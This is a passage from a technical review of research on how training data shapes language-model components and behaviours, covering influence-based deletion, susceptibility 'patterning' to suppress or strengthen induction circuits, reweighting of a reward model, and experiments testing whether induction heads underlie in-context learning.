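This success doesn't confirm that the original examples produced the model's abstention. An influence score estimates the effect of changing an example's weight, and that intervention gave weak results. Rewriting changes what the examples teach, and 1,600 new examples of declining to answer would probably have some effect wherever the researchers put them. Still, the comparison with random examples is useful because it shows that the scores pick out questions for which a different response makes an unusually large difference.

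Even that advantage varied when the method was applied to OLMo2-7B's refusal of harmful requests. On the HarmBench test, where a higher score means safer behaviour, compliant responses lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.42 or 0.58 for the selected groups, compared with 0.63 for random examples. On harmful requests from the WildJailbreak test, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.33 or 0.47 for the selected groups and to 0.35 for random examples, so choosing by influence added little there.

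Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found similar problems with deletion. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by several methods, including influence functions, and deleted the top 10% or 25%. For most behaviours, this reduced the behaviour little more than deleting random examples did. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the top 10% didn't make the model use such wording less often.

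Poor rankings may be part of the reason. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause a model to misbehave more widely, with 6,000 harmless ones. The model trained on this mix misbehaved in 18.7% of its answers. After they deleted 6,000 examples at random and retrained it, the figure was 13.9%. Deleting the 6,000 with the highest influence scores gave 12.2%, only slightly better than random deletion. When they instead chose which examples to delete by having another language model read and rate them, the misbehaviour disappeared.

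But better rankings probably wouldn't solve the whole problem. A model that Rosser and Lee fine-tuned only on coding problems still showed most of the assistant-like behaviours to some degree. They suspect that the base model had already learned these behaviours and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. They also stripped the bold markers from the training examples, but the model used bold as often as before. Refusal was the exception, because deleting the top-ranked examples reduced it and adding such examples to the coding data brought it back.

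Deletion may have had a clear effect on induction heads and little on fine-tuned behaviours partly because Chen and colleagues intervened while the head was first forming, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that may already have the mechanism it needs. It also matters when the effect was measured, because deletion mostly delayed induction heads and its effect would have looked small in a finished model. But measurement timing can't be the whole explanation, since Luo and colleagues followed abstention throughout fine-tuning and still found no reliable effect of deletion.

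Neither fine-tuning study is a full cross-level test. Luo and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that separates answerable from unanswerable questions and used it to describe and select training examples, but they didn't track that direction, or any circuit, in the retrained models. Rosser and Lee likewise used activations to rank examples and then measured only behaviour. It is therefore unclear whether rewriting makes a model better at recognising unanswerable questions or only changes how it responds to those it already recognises. Measuring the direction in each retrained model would help to distinguish the two.

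## Reweighting tokens to prevent a circuit or choose between algorithms

Chen and colleagues chose a component, credited training text with building it, and changed that text to see how the component responded. A researcher could also start with the kind of model they want, such as one without induction heads, and calculate what change to the training data would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026) call this patterning, and use it to suppress or strengthen the induction circuit in a small language model and to influence which of two algorithms a classifier learns.

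In the language model, they change the weight of single tokens instead of whole passages. If the second "urs" in the *Harry Potter* paragraph has a weight of zero in the training loss, the name stays in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict that token.

### Susceptibility

Suppose a small share h of the training distribution moves onto one token in its context, giving that token slightly more weight. The susceptibility of a measurement φ is, up to a constant factor, the rate at which the average of φ over models near the trained one changes as h rises from zero. Researchers can estimate it without retraining, from the same covariance across nearby models that Kreer and colleagues use to calculate influence.

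The difference lies in what φ measures. To study an attention head, Wang and Murfet hold all the other weights at their trained values, vary the head's weights, and measure how much the model's overall loss rises. The average rise reflects how far the head's weights can move before the model gets noticeably worse.

This gives one susceptibility for each head-token pair. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Structural Inference*, interpret the sign after subtracting each head's average. A negative value means changes to the head that make the whole model worse also tend to make this token less likely, so the head probably helps predict the token. A positive value means such changes tend to make the token more likely, so the head probably suppresses it.

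### From a wanted change to a change in the data

The susceptibilities form a matrix χ, with a row for each head and a column for each token. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh,

where dh lists the changes in the tokens' weights and dμ lists the resulting changes in the heads' measurements. Patterning solves this for dh:

dh = χ⁺ dμ.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. A model has far more training tokens than heads, so many different reweightings would give the same result. The pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. If no reweighting can produce the wanted change exactly, the pseudo-inverse gives the closest approximation.

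A singular value decomposition of χ shows which changes in the heads are easy to produce. It splits χ into modes, each linking a pattern across the tokens to a pattern across the heads with a certain strength. Reweighting the data along a mode's token pattern changes the heads along its head pattern, in proportion to the strength. The reweighting needed for a given change along a mode is therefore that change divided by the mode's strength.

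This example uses invented numbers for two heads and two kinds of token. Each entry is the change in a head's measurement when the weight on one kind of token increases by one unit.

| | Repeated pairs | Word endings |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 5 | 4 |
| Head B | 4 | 5 |

Adding one unit to each kind of token raises both measurements by 9. Adding one unit to repeated pairs and removing one from word endings raises head A's measurement by 1 and lowers head B's by 1. The matrix therefore has two modes, one that moves the heads together with a strength of 9 and one that moves them apart with a strength of 1.

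| Wanted change (A, B) | Change in weight (repeated pairs, word endings) |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.11, 0.11) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (0.56, −0.44) |

Changing head A alone takes large, nearly opposite adjustments, because most of what strengthens A also strengthens B. If a third kind of token had the same effects as repeated pairs, the smallest solution for (1, −1) would split the added unit equally between them.

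Weak modes are also sensitive to error. If noise in the estimates turned both 4s into 4.5s, the strengths would become 9.5 and 0.5. The recommended change for (1, 1) would stay almost the same, but the one for (1, −1) would double. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) therefore recommends leaving out the weakest modes or damping them.

### Finding the induction direction

Baker and colleagues studied a three-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several collections of text and code, estimated every head's susceptibility to each token, and used principal component analysis to look for the main patterns in these estimates.

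Almost all the heads responded alike, with positive values for word endings and negative values for word beginnings and spaces. This shared pattern explained about 96% of the variation in Wang and Murfet's analysis of all 16 heads together.

The second component explained only about 2%, but it separated the heads by function. Five heads were at one end: two induction heads, the two previous-token heads that supply them, and a head that attends to the current token. Earlier work had identified these five as the model's induction circuit. The other eleven heads were at the opposite end. The component also separated tokens that were word endings from those in induction patterns, which Baker and colleagues define as repeated pairs whose second token otherwise has at most a 5% probability of following the first. The second component picked out the induction circuit in all four training runs they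 considered, each with a different random seed.

This is good evidence that the component is related to induction, although researchers could label it only because they already knew which heads to look for. Wang and Murfet point out that once the circuit forms, it promotes the repeated token while other heads suppress that token. The component measures the balance between these effects, not the strength of the circuit alone. The split is also cleaner when each head's values are first put on a common scale.

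### Preventing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet weighted each token in the training loss according to its value on the second component. Strong induction patterns have values below −2.

| Run | Value below −2 | Value of −1 | Value above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Quadruple | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

They trained four models with different seeds for each setting. Estimating susceptibilities took so much compute that they did it only for enough text to fill about 4,000 training steps, then repeated that text to train for about 20,000 steps. Training on repeated documents can weaken copying, but the baseline models still formed induction heads on the same repeated text, so the repetition doesn't explain the differences between settings.

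With a weight of zero, almost no induction heads formed. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made them form sooner and reach higher prefix-matching scores. It also seemed to increase their number. Baseline models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with quadruple weight often had three. Previous-token head scores followed a similar pattern.

This effect is much stronger than the delay that Chen and colleagues mostly saw. They masked only about a tenth of the passages in the formation window, whereas Wang and Murfet masked strong induction patterns wherever they occurred and for the whole run, which continued well past the usual formation time. The circuit might still appear with much longer training, but the result suggests that the model must train on at least some predictable repeats to form it, even when no particular set of passages is necessary.

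Lee and colleagues found that the same extra weight early in training can hold the induction head back, which seems to conflict with the quadruple-weight runs. But they applied it for only 500 steps at a time. Extra weight throughout training may hinder the head early on but help it more later.

The intervention also affected more than induction. In the zero-weight model that Wang and Murfet examined, the heads' susceptibility to induction patterns fell to about a tenth of its baseline size, but their responses to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat. On the original text, the baseline model had the lowest loss and the zero-weight model the highest. The loss curves mostly separated around the time the circuit would normally form, as one would expect if the missing circuit caused the difference, although the quadruple-weight model's loss rose above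 the baseline earlier. These comparisons use one seed per setting, and the average loss over all tokens can't show whether the zero-weight model lost only its ability to copy.

Wang and Murfet didn't mask an equal number of other tokens, so their runs don't show how much any heavy masking would have slowed the heads. They also didn't try selecting tokens with a simple rule, such as masking every uncommon pair that has already appeared in the context. That rule might have prevented the circuit just as well and would have needed far less computation, since estimating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much as training the original model.

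The experiment is also only half of a cross-level test, because it links the data to the circuit but measures no behaviour apart from the overall loss. Other researchers have separately tested whether models without these heads also lose the ability to learn from context, by masking all copyable tokens in billion-parameter models.

### Rewriting text to change other patterns

Wang and Murfet also rewrote the training text by hand in two simpler experiments. Earlier researchers had plotted each token's susceptibilities as a point on a map, where tokens that follow long runs of spaces formed a fin. When Wang and Murfet collapsed these runs into single spaces and retrained the model, the fin largely broke up. When they instead replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, the brackets formed a new fin.

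The loss of the first fin is better evidence than the appearance of the new one, because the map of the retrained model used the original text, which still contained the runs of spaces. The map of the bracket model used that model's own modified text. Long runs of brackets are much more common in that text, so part of the new fin could come from the text used for the map rather than from a change in the model. Mapping the original model on the same modified text would separate the two explanations.

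### Two algorithms that fit the same data

Patterning can also target a whole algorithm. Wang and Murfet used a task from earlier work by a team that included Naomi Saphra, in which small transformers judge whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is properly nested, as `(())` is and `))((` isn't.

The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but isn't properly nested, such as `))((`. Two algorithms therefore classify all the training examples correctly. One checks the nesting, and the other only compares the two counts. High accuracy on the omitted strings indicates that a model checks nesting, and accuracy near zero indicates that it compares counts, because counting accepts all of these strings.

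To predict which algorithm a model will learn, Wang and Murfet use the local learning coefficient, a measure of how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. Then

λ = −log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)], in the limit as ε shrinks to zero.

The coefficient λ is the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve the allowed error ε. If a model has a single weight w and a loss of w², the allowed settings form an interval of width 2√ε. Halving ε divides this width by √2, so λ = ½. With a loss of w⁴, the loss is flatter near its minimum, so the width shrinks more slowly and λ = ¼. A lower coefficient therefore means a simpler solution, whose weights can vary more without exceeding the allowed error.

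In Bayesian learning, simpler solutions have an advantage. If solutions A and B fit n training examples equally well, the odds of A over B are roughly

n^(λ_B − λ_A).

With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of A. But a slightly worse fit, with A's average loss higher by less than 0.0005, would eliminate that advantage.

Researchers estimate λ from how much the average loss of nearby models exceeds the trained model's loss. λ is therefore another measurement that has a susceptibility to each training example, and χ now has just two rows, one for each algorithm. To favour nesting, the target is a lower λ for the nesting solution and a higher λ for the counting solution.

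When the two rows are the same size, the solution to the patterning equation is to weight each example in proportion to its susceptibility for counting minus its susceptibility for nesting. Wang and Murfet also assume that the rows are uncorrelated, but a correlation changes only the overall scale of the weights. In the two-head example, the rows are equal in size and strongly correlated, and the target (1, −1) still gives a reweighting proportional to the difference between them.

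### A predicted shift by an unexpected route

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training examples in 30 existing models. They averaged the results for the three models with the highest accuracy on the omitted strings and for the three with the lowest, then looked for examples where the two averages differed most. They found two recognisable types:

- "Almost nested" strings would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `(())))`. Their susceptibility was higher for nesting.
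- "Almost equal" strings have counts that differ by two, and closing parentheses tend to be ahead along the way, as in `)))(`. Their susceptibility was higher for counting.

Both algorithms reject both types of string, so the labels favour neither algorithm. Wang and Murfet generated many more strings of each type and used them to replace incorrect strings in the training set, which had 100,000 correct and 100,000 incorrect examples. They then trained 100 models on each version of the data, one for each combination of ten random seeds and ten orderings of the examples. To check the predicted route, they also measured the learning coefficients of 15 existing models on each version.

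| Training data | Predicted change in complexity | Measured change in complexity | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Nesting rises | Nesting rises, counting barely changes | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Counting rises | Both fall, nesting more | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" result is impressive because the complexity changed as predicted and all 100 models then learned to count. The near misses eliminated the nesting algorithm, although someone choosing data by hand might have expected them to teach a model to check nesting more carefully.

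Wang and Murfet expected the "almost equal" strings to lead more models to learn nesting by making counting more complex. More models did learn nesting, but the strings made both algorithms simpler, and simplified nesting more than counting. This still shifted the relative advantage toward nesting, so a researcher who looked only at the final accuracy would have counted the result as a full success.

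Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a theory of small shifts. They replaced 36,600 incorrect strings to make the "almost nested" data. For the other version, they removed 67,100 and added four copies each of 19,000 new ones, so about two thirds of the incorrect examples were of one type. By these figures, the incorrect class also grew by about 9,000 strings. This smaller change could have had its own effect.

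The choice of strings is another possible cause. Some of the examples that most favoured nesting were correct strings with no obvious common structure. Wang and Murfet set these aside and wrote a rule for the incorrect strings, which favoured nesting almost as strongly. The new data were therefore based on a human description of only some of the strings that favoured nesting, not on the strings themselves.

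The experiment would be more convincing with a comparison dataset, because with only two algorithms, an arbitrary change to the data has a fair chance of moving the models in the intended direction. Adding thousands of unusual strings for which the two susceptibilities are equal would show how much of the shift depends on the difference in susceptibility.

### Where the theory may not hold

A susceptibility describes the response to an infinitesimal change, but setting a token's weight to zero is a large change. If the response were linear, lowering the weight from 1 to 0 would have an equal and opposite effect to raising it from 1 to 2. In the induction experiment, lowering it nearly eliminated the heads, while raising it strengthened them only moderately. Some levelling off is inevitable because a prefix-matching score can't exceed 1, but the susceptibilities still predict the direction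 of an effect better than its size. Testing intermediate weights, such as 0.9 or 1.1, would show where the linear prediction begins to fail.

The measurements also come from models that have finished training, but the intervention applies to new models trained from random weights. The calculation covers only models close to one trained solution, so it can't show how a network first reaches that solution. This makes the success of the induction experiment more surprising than it would seem from the equations. That success may depend on the same tokens mattering for both forming and maintaining the circuit.

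Finally, the theory describes a Bayesian posterior, but developers train models with gradient descent. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the correspondence between the two is a hypothesis, and count their own results as evidence for it. The original parentheses data give some reason for doubt, because models trained on the same examples learned different algorithms depending on the random seed and the order of the data. If training sampled from the posterior, the formula for the odds implies that such a mixture would appear only when the two solutions had almost identical coefficients and losses. Two solutions with perfect accuracy can still have different losses, because the loss also depends on how confident the model is.

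Truong (2026) makes the related point in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* that a susceptibility is an average over nearby models, not a record of what happens when training continues. Truong took checkpoints of a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, tripled the weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) for 200 steps, and compared each run with an otherwise identical one. The effect after 500 steps varied much less between repeats than between checkpoints.

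Truong changed the training algorithm, not the data, so his experiment doesn't test patterning, but the same design could. Researchers could shift the data slightly at a checkpoint, continue several pairs of runs, and check whether the average response matches the susceptibility. Truong also found that internal measurements that helped predict the response within a training run gave no clear advantage in finding checkpoints from other runs that would respond similarly. This suggests caution about carrying measurements over to new models.

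The estimates are another source of error. Elliott and Murfet (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, the estimates converge to the true values as the amount of data grows. But that result assumes accurate sampling from the posterior, and Baker and colleagues call the quality of the sampling the main limitation of their method.

### A larger model

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extended the measurements to Pythia-14M, where susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens formed clusters such as sentence openings, mathematics and code. In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet) reported the first retraining experiment at a much larger scale, which applied the method to a nine-billion-parameter reward model built on Google's Gemma 2. A reward model scores possible answers, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Reward models often favour long or heavily formatted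 answers.

The researchers used a benchmark that separates style from correctness. The correct answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one in its easy pairs, and shorter or less formatted in its hard pairs. They calculated weights for 74,508 training pairs that would raise the loss on the easy pairs and lower it on the hard ones, then retrained the model with five seeds. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy pairs, while the overall score hardly changed.

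Unlike the induction experiment, this one included a control with weights based only on answer length. Those weights did far worse, so the susceptibilities contributed more than a preference for short answers. The test of success is less independent, however, because the same benchmark supplied both the target and the main score. Accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 1.4 percentage points, and the researchers had also consulted that benchmark when choosing their settings.

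As a side effect, the reweighting lowered accuracy by 44.1 points on the easy pairs for benchmark questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a much shorter refusal, because patterning had cut their average weight to 0.27. After they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop was 13.3 points and the gain on the hard pairs remained. The retraining supported their explanation that the low weights on these pairs caused much of the drop, but it tested the model's behaviour and not a component.

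The weights also improved accuracy on the hard pairs in other models, without any new measurements. The gain was 16.0 points in a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters and 13.6 points in one with 27 billion. It was only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture and training history. Reusing weights within a model family matters because calculating them took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

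Wang and colleagues estimate that the changes they asked for were about as large as the losses themselves, far outside the range where a linear prediction should be accurate. They therefore describe the method's success at this strength as an empirical finding that the theory doesn't guarantee. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The intervention therefore changed some examples as well as reweighting the rest.

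The study shows that the calculation is feasible for a large model, but its targets were benchmark losses, so it doesn't show that patterning can control a chosen circuit at that scale. Like the earlier experiments, it fixed the token weights before retraining began. Wang and Murfet hope to eventually update these weights as a model develops. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the timing of reweighting could matter.

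## Tests in which the circuit and the behaviour come apart

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. If they are right, a model without these heads should lose much of its ability to learn in context. Wang and Murfet prevented the heads from forming in a three-million-parameter model, but measured almost no loss in what the model could do. Other researchers have tested the hypothesis by changing training data, and found that the heads and the behaviour didn't always change together.

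### The induction-head hypothesis

A head that only repeats exact sequences would be little help with a task such as translation. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggested that large models contain looser versions, which match a token to a similar one earlier in the context and predict something similar to what followed that earlier token.

Much of Olsson and colleagues' evidence came from timing. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens in the context. This score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that a head's keys could include the previous token, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models,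 which otherwise barely develop it, and appeared earlier in deeper ones. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

They called this evidence strong and causal for the small models but only correlational for large ones. As an alternative explanation, they suggested that models learn around this time to combine the work of successive layers, which would make several mechanisms possible at once, including induction heads.

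Their *Harry Potter* example can also be read more narrowly. During this period, the model's predictions changed mostly on repeated tokens. The model became better at completing "Dursley" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Induction heads would produce this pattern, but it could mean only that the model had learned to copy.

### Two kinds of in-context learning

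Besides the loss-based measure, Olsson and colleagues describe few-shot learning, another common meaning of in-context learning. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains several solved examples of a task and the model has to solve a new one. They expected the two to be correlated on average.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that they depend on different heads. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task shown in the examples. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over correct prompts for a task and inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers. They counted a head as a function-vector head if this made the right answer more likely.

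Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both measures, but heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other. This overlap affected the ablation results. Removing the strongest induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy, but when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did a lot of harm, even with the top induction heads spared. On the loss-based score, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models, though the difference shrank with size.

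Crosbie and Shutova (2025) take the opposite view in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. Sabry and Belz (2025) report in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* that Crosbie and Shutova removed a small share of the strongest induction heads and cut the gains from examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt would attribute at least part of such a loss to heads that do both jobs.

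Even if finished models don't need induction heads for few-shot tasks, they may have needed them earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, and that no heads changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. Researchers can test that idea by changing the training data, but not by ablating heads after training.

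### Noise in parallel phrases

An early experiment of this kind looked for a broader pattern than exact repetition. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, studied pairs of phrases in the same context that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". They reasoned that if two phrases belong together, training on the earlier one should help a model predict the end of the later one:

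strength of the pair = log-probability of the later phrase's last token after one training step on the earlier phrase − its log-probability before that step.

Scoring every pair would have taken too long, so they took each step on a batch of 128 earlier phrases. On a sample of texts, the resulting scores correlated at 0.71 with scores computed one phrase at a time.

They then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token in the strongest pairs, and continued training four sizes of GPT-2 on the altered text. Few-shot accuracy, measured as the margin above chance on nine tasks, fell by 51.1% on average. Putting the same number of random tokens in random places lowered it by 1.5%. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, the models did about as well in both conditions, so they hadn't lost the skills.

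Exact repeats explained only part of the drop in accuracy. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues left alone all pairs that ended in the same two tokens, accuracy still fell by 37.9%. Strangely, accuracy on a task that only requires copying the input fell by 81.8%, although the repeats were still there to learn from.

Copying may have collapsed because the models use loosely matching induction heads for both exact and approximate patterns. The models may instead have learned to rely less on the prompt in general, because familiar patterns in the altered text often ended in a random token. Chen, Zhao and colleagues did not measure any heads, and they presented the link to induction as a conjecture. Their experiment also began after the models had finished ordinary training, so it shows more clearly what can destroy few-shot learning than what creates it.

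### Masking everything a model could copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models from scratch and measured both the heads and the behaviour. Their method, HAPAX (from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text), masks a token from the training loss if it has already followed the same predecessor in the context. The method selects these tokens based on the mechanism itself, without using influence scores.

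| Token | Mrs | D | urs | ley | Mr | D | urs | ley | Mrs | Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair seen before? | | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Counts in the loss? | | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

The second D still counts, although the token has appeared before, because nothing in the context shows that D follows "Mr".

Şahin and colleagues trained two models of one billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one, called HAPAX, with 31.7% of the tokens masked according to a rule. To test copying, they gave each model a random sequence of 25 tokens, then repeated the sequence without its last token, which the model had to supply. After 5,000 steps, the normal model succeeded 93.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens masked at random,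 scored 93.5%. The drop in copying therefore depended on which tokens they masked. Wang and Murfet's induction experiment lacked this random-masking control.

The attention heads changed as well. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, most of them after a sudden rise. In the HAPAX model only one did, and its score rose gradually. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, six attended to the token they should have copied but lowered its probability, compared with two in the normal model.

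The masking rule helps to explain this. It masks every token that copying an earlier pair would predict correctly and keeps every token that copying would predict wrongly. "Potter" in the table is one of the kept tokens, so a model that copies what followed "Mrs" is penalised there. HAPAX therefore trains the model not to copy, as well as withholding the reward for copying. A more neutral version would also mask the tokens that mislead a copying model, but that would leave even less text to train on.

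The HAPAX model could still copy, but by the end of training its accuracy on random sequences was about a third of the normal model's (66% lower). Şahin and colleagues suggest one reason some prefix matching persists: previous-token heads are useful for other things, such as assembling words from fragments, and later heads may pick up information from them without being trained to. When the researchers inserted the output of a trained layer containing a previous-token head into an untrained network, that network's highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

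### Tasks whose answers are not in the prompt

The important test uses abstractive tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". Şahin and colleagues used 34 such tasks, with five solved examples in each prompt.

Some of the tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples by chance. Person-Instrument, for instance, has four. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation using examples that didn't include the right answer.

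| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

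The averages suggest that a model with much weaker induction heads can do about as well as a normal model on these tasks, and better when copying can't help. The second comparison overstates HAPAX's ability, though. In a sentiment task with two possible labels, excluding the right answer from the examples leaves all five with the wrong label. The normal model scored 2.7% on such prompts and the HAPAX model 36.8%. A model that has learned to avoid repetition tends to favour the right label here even if it understands the passage no better. The same tendency hurts on ordinary prompts, where the HAPAX model scored 17.4%, far below both the normal model's 64.6% and what guessing between the two labels would give.

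Translation and word forms give clearer evidence, because their answers rarely recur and excluding those that do changes almost nothing. The HAPAX model was better at both. It turned present-tense verbs into the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the normal model. Part of its lead may come from how Şahin and colleagues averaged the loss. They averaged it over only the unmasked tokens, which gives each about 1.5 times its usual weight. A comparison with the random-masking model could have tested this, but they stopped training that model at step 5,000 and report no results for it on these tasks.

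The HAPAX model did worse than the normal model on tasks whose answers do appear in the prompt, as expected if those tasks rely on copying. When asked to choose the first of three listed words, the normal model succeeded 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%.

Two larger models, each with 2.8 billion parameters, gave a similar result. The HAPAX model averaged 25.2% on the 34 tasks and the normal model 23.0%. With the answers excluded, the averages were 30.3% and 18.4%.

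Each of these comparisons uses one training run per condition, and the published margins of error cover the choice of test questions, not variation between runs. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of billion-parameter models with other seeds, on different hardware and with a different number format. The normal models had 8 and 9 heads above 0.8, while the HAPAX models had 1 and 2. Accuracy on the abstractive tasks again rose at about the same time in both kinds of model. The general pattern therefore seems reliable, but a difference as small as that between 20.6% and 19.5% could easily be due to chance.

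A stricter version of HAPAX gave a less favourable result. It also masked tokens that could be copied from a near match, such as "National" with and without a space in front, which raised the masked share to 52.5%. Copying fell by 89% relative to the normal model, but many other abilities also declined. Average accuracy was 10.9% on ordinary prompts and 12.8% with answers excluded, both below the normal model's. Either the looser kind of induction that Olsson and colleagues had in mind does contribute to these abilities, or masking half the text leaves too little to learn from. Masking 52.5% of the tokens at random would help to decide between these explanations. Translation improved to 7.9%, which is evidence against the first.

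### Whether induction heads are a stepping stone

Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads still developed under HAPAX, which suppresses induction heads, and that removing them hurt performance on the abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with high prefix-matching scores. With answers excluded, the two models also began to improve at similar points in training. If function-vector heads could develop only from induction heads, the suppression should have delayed or prevented them. A sudden, widespread rise in prefix matching is therefore not a necessary stage in their development. A single strong induction head might still be enough for them to develop from, and the HAPAX model had one.

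These runs also don't show what a normal model relies on, because a model trained without a mechanism may learn a substitute. There is some evidence that this happened. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero, whereas the HAPAX models lost less. Şahin and colleagues conclude that masking made learning from context more distributed. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are more relevant to normal models, and they suggest that induction heads contribute little to few-shot accuracy in those models, at least above a billion parameters. The importance of previous-token heads doesn't contradict this, because they can serve many circuits.

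### What the loss-based score measures

The HAPAX models that kept their few-shot abilities failed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In the two additional normal models, this drop rose to 0.45 by step 1,600 and settled at 0.42. In the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning they predicted late tokens worse than early ones.

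Copying can dominate this score, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of tokens at position 50 could be copied from earlier in the text, and 40% at position 500. A model without induction heads has a loss of 4 on every token, while a model with them has a loss of 1 on copyable tokens and 4 on the rest.

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without induction heads | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
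| With induction heads | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 | 0.9 |

The second model's score is much higher, although it makes no better use of context for any token it can't copy.

Şahin and colleagues checked this by computing the score only from samples in which neither token could be copied. The normal model's score no longer rose suddenly, and the HAPAX model did at least as well. The normal model's result is more informative, because HAPAX's poor overall score partly reflects its training against copying.

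This weakens Chen, Luo and Pan's claim that their removal and repetition runs gave direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. They measured in-context learning with a version of the loss-based score, on Wikipedia articles that repeat many names and phrases. A stronger induction head would raise that score just by copying, which is close to what defines the head. Their result can still count as evidence about copying in natural text, but not about few-shot learning, which they didn't test.

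Splitting the score into copyable and non-copyable tokens would fix much of this, and researchers could do it with the checkpoints of any existing experiment. If the credited passages changed the score only on copyable tokens, those runs would not support the broader claim. A change on non-copyable tokens would be harder to explain by copying and would suggest that something more general in the data was responsible.

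### Adding practice at copying

If induction heads drive in-context learning, training data that strengthens the heads should also improve in-context learning. Sabry and Belz tested this with Bi-Induct, which inserts snippets into ordinary training text. Each snippet consists of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. The chance of inserting a snippet before each natural passage fell steadily from 50% at the start of training to zero, averaging 25%. In other versions, they reversed the second half of the snippet, which should encourage copying backwards, or chose between the two directions at random.

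They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three seeds per size. They used the same amount of computation for every model of a given size, so the snippets replaced some of the natural text.

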